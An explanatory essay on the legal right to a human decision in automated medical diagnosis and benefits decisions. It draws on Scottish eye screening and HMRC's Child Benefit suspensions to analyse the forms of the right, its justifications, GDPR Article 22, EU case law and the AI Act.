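# When the law requires a human doctor or official: AI in diagnosis and public benefits decisions

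## What a right to a human could mean

A right to a human is a legal entitlement to have a person take part in a decision, or a conversation, that a machine could handle. Public bodies now use software to read medical scans, refuse payment for treatment and check benefit claims. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the idea, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some version of the right. It is less clear what they have endorsed. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, describes both a constitutional right and a technical requirement to keep "humans in the loop". A person affected by a decision can insist on a constitutional right, but may never hear of a technical requirement, which binds whoever builds or runs the system.

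In Scotland, the health service invites a woman with diabetes for an eye test every year or two, because the disease can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, before she notices anything wrong. The service photographs her retina, and a program called iGradingM checks the pictures first. It classes each test as either readable with no sign of disease or in need of manual grading, according to *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). If her test is readable and shows no sign of disease, no human grader has to look at it, and she comes back for her next routine test. In England, a human grader looks at every picture. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the health service, did not recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation on the evidence in May 2026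 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The other person is a mother whose Child Benefit stopped. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports her case and those of other families who lost the payment. Official records showed her taking a flight, but she had never checked in because she was in hospital with sepsis. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, had started comparing its list of claimants with travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Those records come mainly from details that carriers send before departure. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that they show somebody meant to travel, and they still include people who missed the flight. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry,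 then asked claimants to prove they lived in the country.

### Four forms of the right

A legislator who wanted to give these two women a right to a human could mean any of four things.

| Form of the right | What the patient would get | What the claimant would get |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision: a person weighs the case and decides, with or without a machine's advice | A grader who studies her pictures and grades them | An official who weighs the travel record against other evidence and decides whether to suspend |
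| Sign-off: a machine proposes an outcome, which takes effect only when a person approves it | A grader who approves "no disease" before she hears it | An official who approves the suspension before the money stops |
| Review on request: a machine decides, and a person decides afresh if the affected person asks | A grader, if she thinks to ask for one | An official who takes up the case after the money has stopped |
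| Human contact: being able to speak to a person, whoever or whatever makes the decision | Someone to explain the result | Someone who answers the telephone |

A human decision and a sign-off look similar on paper because both require a person to act before the outcome is final. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish them by how much the human's answer can change the outcome. If a route planner offers a driver one route, the driver can only accept or refuse it. If it offers several, the driver's choice determines the result, but only once, at the end. If the driver and planner work out the journey together, from the departure time to the number of stops, the driver shapes the result throughout. The simplest form of sign-off is like being offered one route. A grader who can only click yes or no can stop a bad result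 but cannot replace it with a better one, so a rule that requires sign-off must also specify who takes over the case when the grader says no.

People also approve decisions because a machine proposed them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats such decisions as equivalent in effect to automated ones. Similarly, the legal test for a solely automated decision depends on whether a human played any meaningful part in the individual case.

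Review on request suits the claimant far better than the patient. The claimant knows that something has gone wrong because the money is missing, but a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared gets good news, which hardly anyone appeals. Even the claimant has to ask for the review, and her household goes without the money in the meantime. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics whose views appear in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), argue that people should be able to get this kind of human review whenever an AI system assisted the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

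How much it helps to reach a human by telephone depends on what that person has the power to do. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants about the first large round of travel checks. Partway through, it began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending further documents, so a call could now restart a payment. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between whether a human is involved and whether one appears to be. A chatbot that passes for a clerk gives only the appearance of human involvement. The reverse is true for an English patient whose eyes are graded by a real person she may never meet or speak to.

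Versions of the right also differ in who gets to invoke it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that it can work as a complete opt-out from the machine or as a right of appeal. *The right to human decision* adds a third possibility, a ban on machines for certain kinds of decision. An opt-out provides a human to anyone who asks in advance, while a ban provides one to everybody, including claimants who would prefer a machine's answer today to an official's next month.

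### The stages of a decision

People usually use "the decision" to mean the fourth of six stages. A person applies; the agency gathers evidence; it makes a finding of fact; it decides what follows from that finding; it gives notice; and the person may appeal. If the law requires only "a human", an agency can comply by involving someone at almost any of these stages, or even before them. Huq points out that people design every learning system, select its data and label the examples, so in a loose sense no decision is free of humans. He concludes that the right has content only if it requires a person to exercise judgement at a specific moment, after the machine has classified the individual in question.

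HMRC's travel checks show how much the timing of a human check matters. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office sent back the names of claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that the claimants still had jobs in Britain, and if they found any, they dropped the case before anyone wrote to the family. Those staff were not available in time for the larger rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do at the start and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped.

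HMRC also dropped the pilot's telephone interviews because few claimants attended. In the rollout, people whose recorded travel was to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, compared with six pages for the earlier letter. Claimants could still ask HMRC to reconsider, or appeal. Both versions of the process involved humans, but only the pilot had one of them check whether the claimant had a job in Britain before the family lost its income. HMRC moved the payroll check back to the start when the process resumed in March 2026.

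In Scottish eye screening, software can make a finding without a human. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review of a proposal to bring such software to England, says the software would not diagnose anyone, but would sort patients into low and high risk ahead of human grading. That description is fair for high-risk patients, but a human need not grade a low-risk patient's pictures, in which case the software's result stands until her next test. The English proposal would also send a random tenth of the low-risk pictures to a human. This is a sensible check on the software, but it gives no particular patient a right to human grading, since she has no say in whether her pictures are selected.

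In some designs, the system determines which cases go to a human. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between a claimant's income records and her declared income, and passes the case to an official. The same briefing warns against assuming that a system will do this unless someone has designed it to. An official who sees only the cases the system refers cannot correct mistakes in those it wrongly classifies as easy.

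### Rules, learned models and language models

The kind of system determines what a reviewer can check. A rule-based system, which need not involve AI, applies fixed, written criteria. The travel match was close to this, since it tested whether a person had been absent for 12 weeks or longer. A reviewer can read such a criterion, ask whether it fits the law, and check the facts that went in. Faults in these systems tend to repeat. In the records, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border appeared never to have returned. The rule worked as written, but the data had the same gap for everyone who took that route home. An official who understood one of these cases could have corrected the rest.

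A learned model derives its own criterion from past examples. Huq describes the common type as a function, *f*(*x*), that takes an input *x* and returns a category *y*. In eye screening, *x* is a photograph and *y* is "disease" or "no disease". People choose the categories beforehand, and the model learns from examples how to assign pictures to them. The Scottish program uses a learned model called a support vector machine, an older technique for learning to separate one class of examples from another.

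A learned model relies on correlations, which can mislead in ways that no written rule would. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a model that put pneumonia patients with asthma in the low-risk group because such patients had done well in the past. They had done well because doctors gave them much better care. Checking a patient's data could not reveal the mistake, since the data were correct. Finding it took someone who knew about asthma. The reviewer of a learned model therefore has to examine the case herself, and it helps to know the model's confidence and its error rate for similar patients.

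A language model is trained to produce text in reply to text. It can summarise a claimant's file, draft the refusal letter or answer her questions in a chat window, so it may affect the evidence, the notice and the human contact without formally deciding anything. It also gives reasons when asked. These can help a reviewer, but they may be fluent and plausible without describing how the model produced its output. The reviewer needs the original documents and a record of what the official typed and what the model returned. Chiodo and colleagues use this kind of exchange between a person and a model as an example of the most involved human role. They argue that such arrangements, which make a result easier to explain, also make it harder to say who is responsible for it.

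### Discretion and adverse decisions

Discretion is legal room for an official to choose between outcomes on the same facts. It is easily confused with judgement. An official needs judgement to tell from payroll records whether somebody has a genuine job in Britain, but whether she has one is a question of fact. Grading an eye for disease also takes judgement. Two graders may disagree, and a third then settles the matter, but none of them can choose whether the disease is there.

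The suspension of Child Benefit did involve discretion. HMRC told the auditors that the legislation left it room to act where eligibility appeared to be in question. In 2025 it used that discretion to stop payments first and ask claimants afterwards. From March 2026 it gave them a month to reply before suspending payments. A machine could carry out either policy, but every family would then be subject to a choice that somebody had made once for all of them. A mother who is in hospital and cannot answer a letter needs an official with the power to depart from the policy, because a clerk who can only confirm that the names match cannot help her.

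A right to a human could be limited to adverse decisions, which refuse, reduce, suspend or reclaim something a person wants or has. Human time is scarce, and few people want an official to delay a decision in their favour. When HMRC began to restore some payments automatically in the autumn of 2025, a rule requiring an official to sign off each one would have hurt the families it was meant to protect. But the limit would exclude the patient told "No disease, come back in two years", because that result refuses her nothing, even though she could lose some of her sight if it is wrong.

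### Who owes the right

The state has a different role in each case. HMRC decides the claimant's case, so a right to a human concerns HMRC's own procedure. The health service provides the patient's care, and whether she gets a human depends on how it staffs the screening programme. If she moved across the Scottish border from Carlisle to Dumfries, she would lose her guaranteed human grader even though her eyes were the same.

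When the state is the payer, it decides whether to fund a treatment. By then a doctor has usually examined the patient and recommended it, so the dispute is over whether a second human must review the case before the state refuses to pay. When the state licenses doctors and devices, it decides who may practise and what may be sold, including autonomous devices, which give a result without a clinician interpreting it. Under licensing rules, the patient gets a human's involvement indirectly, through limits on what others may do, and she may have no power to insist on it or waive it.

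One decision can also involve several offices. The Home Office supplied the travel data and HMRC stopped the payments. The board that oversaw the data sharing told the National Audit Office that HMRC's handling of the enquiries was outside its remit. A right against "the government" would have left the claimant to work out which of them had to provide a human.

Anyone deciding whether a person has such a right, or ought to have it, should start with what the human is for, since a person who is there to catch errors needs different powers from one who is there to listen. The next step is to look at the existing law, first the general rules on automated decisions and then the particular rules for diagnosis, refusals of coverage and benefits claims. The law may require a human who makes no difference, so the rules should be considered alongside the evidence on whether doctors and officials improve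 the machine's decisions. The expense and delay should be considered next. The last step is to choose among the four forms and draft a rule that names the stage, the kind of case and the body that must supply the human.

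## Why require a human, and what each reason asks for

Lawmakers who adopt a right to a human decision tend to give several reasons for it at once. Shany collected these reasons from preambles, drafting records and explanatory reports in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023). Lawmakers argue that automated decisions may be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody is accountable for them, that the people affected cannot take part, and that a system without empathy deals with a person's "data shadow" instead of the person. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany presents these reasons as a record of how lawmakers have defended the right, not as a finding that the defence succeeds.

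Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, even though some narrower rights may be justified. He considers decisions that suit machines, which officials make in large numbers and for which they hold many past cases. He tests four grounds for requiring a human: accuracy across the whole population, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and wider effects on how the state behaves. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. Some may still justify a right at a particular stage of a decision, and legislators usually have to settle that narrower question.

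### The unusual case

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody caught the error until one official took the trouble to check the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells Taylor's story, and Huq returns to it throughout his article because it is so awkward for his position.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) offers an explanation for mistakes of this kind. It argues that software works best with things an agency can count, and that databases record what people did but not why. A travel record, for example, shows a booking but not a case of sepsis. Part of this argument is out of date, since a language model can now read a hospital letter. But someone still has to ask for the letter, and the process needs a stage for receiving it.

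Huq replies that one rescued applicant does not show that human review improves decisions overall, because reviewers also overturn correct results. His example is American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, and by one estimate the differences between judges then doubled. How doctors and benefits officials perform is a separate empirical question. Huq also objects to limiting review to people who lose. Some who appeal will qualify, as Catherine Taylor did. Others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, do not qualify but have the money or education to appeal, and a reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart. Each Elizabeth Taylor who wins may take a benefit that a needier person could have had. He adds that the law often fixes a closed list of relevant facts, which leaves a reviewer little to consider.

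That last point does not fit the mother whose Child Benefit stopped. She wanted HMRC to know that she had been in hospital and had never boarded the plane, not to make an exception to the rules on absence from Britain. A closed rule limits which facts matter, but the agency can still get those facts wrong.

One of Huq's examples, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, helps to show what was wrong with the evidence against her. A laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on the actual colour. Huq accepts evidence like the owner's for predictions. He sees a drawback in using it to establish what somebody did, because people have less reason to behave well if the finding would be the same either way. He regards that as the state's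 loss, not as grounds for an individual to complain. A flight booking is evidence like the owner's, since it looks the same whether or not the passenger flew. But a family that loses its income because of a booking seems to have its own grounds for complaint.

The complaint supports having a human decide at the fact-finding stage when a case differs from those the system was built to handle, and offering review on request when the person knows something the agency does not. The woman whose eyes the Scottish software cleared is unlikely to ask for a review, so the screening service has to spot what is unusual in her case. It could, for instance, send a grader every picture that the software classifies with low confidence.

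### Being heard

People may want a hearing even if it will not change the result. Huq cites the view that people lose self-worth when they cannot explain themselves. Huq also cites research by psychologist Tom Tyler and others that links a fair hearing from an official with later obedience to the law, though other researchers have challenged that evidence. Shany notes that Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, protects people from significant, solely automated decisions made without considering their views.

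Huq doubts that the law values participation for its own sake. American defendants may represent themselves, but only within strict formal limits, and legislatures alter people's entitlements without hearing from each of them. If a person wants to understand an algorithm's result, a second program designed to explain the first may help her more than an official could. He suggests that the remaining interest in participation may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how one deals with the state.

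He may be right about people who want only to be listened to. But most claimants also have something to tell the agency, which is most useful before it decides. Few families took part in the telephone interviews in HMRC's pilot, yet thousands rang once the larger round of checks had begun. A claimant probably values the offer of a conversation more when she knows that her payment is about to stop and why.

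The need to be heard is therefore a reason to require that claimants can speak to a person while evidence is being gathered, before an adverse decision takes effect. The person on the telephone must be able to record what the claimant says and delay the decision until somebody has considered it. The need to be heard is not by itself a reason to require a human to approve awards, since a claimant who gets everything she applied for has nothing to add. In eye screening, a patient who has noticed blurred vision needs to be able to tell a clinician, whether a person or software grades her photographs.

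### Reasons to argue with

A related argument is that the state should give reasons when it takes something away from a person, because reasons show respect for her and give her something to answer. Huq accepts the ideal but points out that officials often fall short of it. Police typically give no explicit justification when they stop people in the street, and neither does the Supreme Court when it declines to hear appeals. He adds that human minds are opaque too. He also thinks a machine's decision does have reasons behind it, because its designers chose its purpose, its data and its measure of success in advance.

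Those reasons explain why the system exists, but the claimant wants the reason for her own result. She could not dispute an explanation of why HMRC compares its claimants with travel records, but if HMRC told her that its records showed her leaving on a certain date and not coming back, she could produce her hospital notes. A rule-based system can give that reason without a human. So this argument supports a duty to give specific reasons at the notice stage, whether a person or a machine decided, and review by a person on request at the appeal stage, because there is little point in contesting a reason if nobody can be persuaded. A learned model may not give a specific reason. If the claimant is told only that the software rated her claim as high risk, she has nothing to rebut, so the reviewer has to supply their own reasons.

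### Someone answerable

Lawmakers also worry that nobody will answer for an automated decision. Solove and Matsumi mention the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Automated decisions also have people behind them, but the person affected seldom finds out who they are.

Requiring sign-off puts a person's name to every outcome, but that person may have had very little choice. An official who departs from the software's proposal may have to justify herself at length, whereas one who accepts it can move on to the next case. Solove and Matsumi also cite research suggesting that automation weakens operators' sense of responsibility. The temporary workers who handled HMRC's enquiries had far less influence over what happened to families than the managers who designed the process.

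Making a named senior official responsible for the system before it handles any cases serves answerability better than requiring sign-off in each case. Sign-off adds something only if the person signing has the time and authority to refuse. A cruder argument for sign-off, which does not depend on anyone's judgement, is that it limits how often an agency can use a power. Automation reduces the work of using a power, so an agency uses it more. If an official has to approve each suspension of benefit, the agency can suspend only as many as its officials can get through. Huq thinks this sort of friction may be desirable for some powers, and gives lethal drones as an example. He would treat it as a matter of institutional design, because it protects the public at large and does not depend on any one person's claim.

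### Dignity and empathy

Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, proposes two rights that people often treat as one. The first, a right to meaningful human contact, comes from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research body, and often comes up in debates about care robots for the elderly, solitary confinement and the isolation of psychiatric patients. The second is a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions, which Van Kolfschooten defends partly because algorithms may lack a professional's nuance and empathy. If the concern is empathy, a nurse can address it by sitting with the patient while software reads the scan, without making the decision.

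Huq questions whether a human is always the more dignified option. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who has little time and may dislike her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that an automated interface might spare benefit claimants some of the stigma.

Patients' support for AI in diagnosis depends a good deal on what they are asked. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62.0 per cent of the 12,652 patients who answered were positive about health facilities that use AI to assist with diagnosis. The figure was 79.7 per cent among self-described AI experts and 46.2 per cent among people who said they knew nothing about AI. The question was about assistance, with a doctor presumably still in charge. Support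 falls when no doctor is involved. According to *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 78 per cent of women in a study representative of the Dutch population did not fully support software reading mammograms without a radiologist.

Experiments suggest that even AI assistance can reduce trust in a doctor. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes how Chen and Cui showed 1,762 American adults descriptions of doctors that were identical except for what they said about AI. People trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned AI assistance. In an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 40 per cent of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis from a human clinician, but only 26 per cent signed up for one from a computer. Both groups received the same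 information about accuracy, so a belief that the computer made more mistakes should not account for the gap. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* explains that Longoni's team attributed this sort of reluctance partly to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an algorithm will overlook a patient's particular circumstances.

Whether people miss human warmth is less clear, at least in writing. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviewed studies comparing doctors' messages with language models' and found mixed results that often favoured the model. In one 2023 study, evaluators chose the chatbot's answer 78.6 per cent of the time.

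None of these studies included benefits claimants, whose position differs from that of patients. A parent claiming Child Benefit cannot switch to another tax authority the way a patient can choose another clinic. She may also have more reason than a patient to fear the official's opinion of her. Dignity is a reason to offer both of them human contact, especially when somebody has to give bad news, but they should be free to decline because some people would rather not face anyone. Dignity does not determine who makes the decision.

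### A decision-maker who could stand in her place

The reasons so far mostly depend on what machines do badly, and they may weaken as machines improve. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue instead that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement, so that they decide each case with the thought that the roles might have been reversed. Their main example is the criminal jury. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. On this view, it would be wrong to replace a juror with a machine even if the machine reached better verdicts.

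*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), by the same two authors, connects the idea with mercy, which it describes as essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi 2023) answers that role-reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. Huq objects that mercy is a gift to which nobody has a right. This seems to prove less than he wants, because a claimant with no right to leniency can still have a right to put her case to somebody able to grant it.

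Role-reversal matters where the law leaves discretion over what should follow from the facts, a limit that the courtroom example tends to hide. It does not help establish the facts themselves, since a grader who might develop diabetes herself does not see the photograph any more clearly for it. Solove and Matsumi draw much the same line in criminal law between whether the defendant committed the crime, which has a correct answer, and the length of the sentence, which depends on what one thinks punishment is for. The argument therefore supports having a human decide whether to suspend the payments of a mother in hospital, and it favours an official who might one day claim Child Benefit over a contractor abroad who never could.

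### Refusing the machine or asking for a second opinion

Some patients object to AI itself, however well it works. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to insist on a diagnosis and treatment plan made entirely by physicians. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they describe this mainly as a political right to act on reasonable concerns about the place of AI in a future society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but not their reasoning, because somebody would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational enough to qualify. Van Kolfschooten's right against automated medical decisions doesn't require that judgment. It would let a patient, in certain circumstances, refuse care based on AI, including AI that only assists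 a doctor, and still have access to a less automated alternative.

An objection of this kind supports letting patients opt out before the decision and have a human make it instead. Nothing needs to change for other patients. But Ploug and Holm have come to think that refusal protects patients poorly. It keeps the patient away from a faulty result without correcting it, and she loses whatever the AI would have done well. As AI improves, patients will lose more by refusing, and fewer will feel able to refuse.

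They propose a right to a second opinion instead, which the health system would have a duty to arrange. The opinion must be independent of the first, but it need not come from a doctor, and another AI system might provide it. The other proposals do not separate independence from human review in this way. A doctor who has already seen the software's answer may be less independent of it than a second program would be. But two programs trained on the same photographs may miss the same disease, so someone would have to show that their errors differ. In the Scottish patient's case, a second program could check every picture, including those of people who would never think to ask, but it would not help a patient who objects to AI on principle. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that by 2025 Ploug and his co-authors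 wanted patients to have both rights, along with a right to an explanation.

### A right to a better decision

Huq would replace the right to a human with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. He would put scarce resources into testing and auditing the whole system rather than into individual review, which benefits those who know how to ask for it, because fixing the system benefits everyone.

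Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that people should get whichever decision is better, whether a human or a machine makes it, and expects that some will eventually demand a right to the machine. He points out that claimants can wait years for a human ruling, and that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute service are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. Huq mentions the case of Flint, Michigan, which gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

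"Better" has a fairly clear meaning for pipes and for eye screening, where one can count missed disease and false alarms. Its meaning is less clear when HMRC chooses between stopping payments at once and giving families a month to reply. Both policies could use the same data and be equally accurate about who had left the country. They differ in who bears the cost of a mistake while HMRC looks into it, and better calibration cannot settle who should. Huq concedes that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component, and Coglianese makes a similar exception for fundamental value choices. Their case against requiring a human is therefore much stronger for findings of fact than for decisions about how the state acts on them.

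Even when the error is factual, system-wide audits offer little to the person whose case went wrong. For Huq, the main question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. But a system that is right about 99 claimants in 100 might be well calibrated and still leave the hundredth without a payment, and an audit next year would come too late to help with her rent. She needs a quick review when she asks for one. That review would also help with the audit because, as Huq allows, individual reviews can reveal faults in the whole system.

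## General rules on automated decisions in Europe, Britain and the United States

A claimant in the European Union who wants a person to review a machine's decision would turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives her a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings bind national courts, treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an agency that ignores it breaks the law even if nobody objects.

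The cases of the diabetic patient and the mother whose Child Benefit stopped help explain the prohibition's conditions and exceptions. Because British law now differs, we will assume for now that both live in Dublin and that the Irish authorities treat them as the British ones did.

### Working through Article 22

The rule first requires a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly. Stopping a family's payment is clearly a decision. Clearing a set of retinal photographs is less obviously one, but the Court's ruling on credit scores, discussed below, makes it hard for a health service to argue that the software only sorts pictures.

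The decision must also be solely automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators finalised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that its staff had played a largely symbolic part. By that standard, the experienced staff in HMRC's pilot, who searched payroll records before they pursued a case, made the decisions themselves. A temporary worker who suspended a payment because a name was on a list, with nothing else to consult, probably would not count as human involvement.

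The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The regulators' guidelines give the refusal of child benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the mother's case clearly qualifies. They also list access to health services among the matters with similarly significant effects. That might cover the patient, but a correct "no disease" result changes little for her, and most such results are correct. A lawyer for the health service would say that the effect is slight, and the patient's lawyer would point to the consequences of a missed disease. The Court's two leading cases do not settle the point because both concerned refusals.

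A decision that meets all these conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefits agency has no contract with a claimant, and somebody who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so the agency will normally need a law. Any member state can pass one, so Article 22 does not stop a parliament from letting software make benefits decisions, though the parliament has to authorise this openly and protect the people affected.

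Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, a person has at least the right to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures". The Court largely closed that gap in 2023, when it relied on the GDPR's preamble to hold that those measures must also include human intervention. The mother could therefore, in effect, get a human review on request. She would have no right under Article 22 to an official's decision before the payment stopped, and nothing in the GDPR restores the payment while she waits. The agency has a month to respond to her request and can take two more if the case is complex.

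A further restriction applies to health data, which a solely automated decision may use only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest that have a basis in law. Hospitals normally process patients' records under a different provision, which covers diagnosis and care and does not satisfy this restriction. If "no disease" is a decision with significant effects, the Dublin screening service needs either explicit consent from every patient or a law that meets the public interest condition.

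### When a score counts as a decision

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body produce a score and another act on it. The Court ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

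The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA knew how it had reached the score but said it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the decision it had made.

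The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores claims for a benefits agency, or to one public body that sends names to another. If HMRC had stopped payments based only on the Home Office's list of names, a court following SCHUFA could have treated the list as the decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling within weeks, in a dispute over software that scored jobseekers.

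It is still unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". The better test is probably what officials do when other evidence contradicts the score. Counting how often they follow it is less informative, because they would also have good reason to follow a very accurate score nearly every time.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what a person affected by an automated decision may learn about it. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the scoring company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step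 would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how different the person's data would have had to be to change the result.

That would tell the mother that her payment would have continued if the records had shown her coming home, which is close to the specific reason she needed. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation in each case.

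The right to this explanation mainly concerns solely automated decisions. If an agency gives an official real power over the outcome, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant may lose both the explanation and the protection of the prohibition. She can still ask for a copy of her data, and national administrative law may require reasons, but she may find it harder to learn how the software affected the decision.

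### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal dropped the phrase about a right "not to be subject" to automated decisions. Instead, an organisation could make a significant decision solely by machine "only where" one of three conditions held. These conditions were the old exceptions, but the proposal added that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes this addition.

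The addition matters because regulators currently read "necessary" strictly. They do not accept that a company needs to automate if it could reach the same end less intrusively, for instance by having staff look at applications. The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) added that the change could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. The second objection seems stronger, because "only where" still forbids anything outside the list, although a person may find it easier to insist on something that is written as her right.

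Neither change would make much difference to the mother, because a benefits agency relies on legislation. The changes could matter more to a patient whose private insurer refuses to pay for treatment under a contract.

The Council, which represents the member states, struck out the rewrite in its February 2026 draft, which would have left Article 22 as it was, but had brought back a milder version by 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft of that date, restores the "right not to be subject" and repeats the right to human intervention, but still lets a company automate a contractual decision that a human could make. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June,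 has almost the same wording on Article 22. In both drafts the express guarantee of human intervention covers contracts and consent, so people subject to decisions authorised by law would still depend on the Court's reading of the preamble.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, identifies the agreed text as document ST-14756-2026. That document contains the Council's exact wording on Article 22, which may differ from the June draft after four more months of negotiation.

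The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can start only after that. Until they agree on a law and it takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

### What the AI Act adds

The Commission's package also included changes to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, which are already in force. Representatives of the member states confirmed a deal on 13 May 2026 (dig.watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). In its June note, the Council scheduled formal approval for 29 June, and the new deadlines took effect in July, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Duties for "high-risk" systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

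Annex III includes software that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Medical AI is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it goes on sale, as with most diagnostic software.

The Act's preamble excludes purely rule-based systems, so a system that only matches travel records against a list of claimants would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to it.

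| Duty | Who owes it | Benefits software | Diagnostic device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26) | The organisation using it | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that the system is helping to decide about them (Article 26) | The organisation using it | Yes | No |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | The public body using it | Yes | No |
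| Explain the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | The organisation using it | Yes | No |
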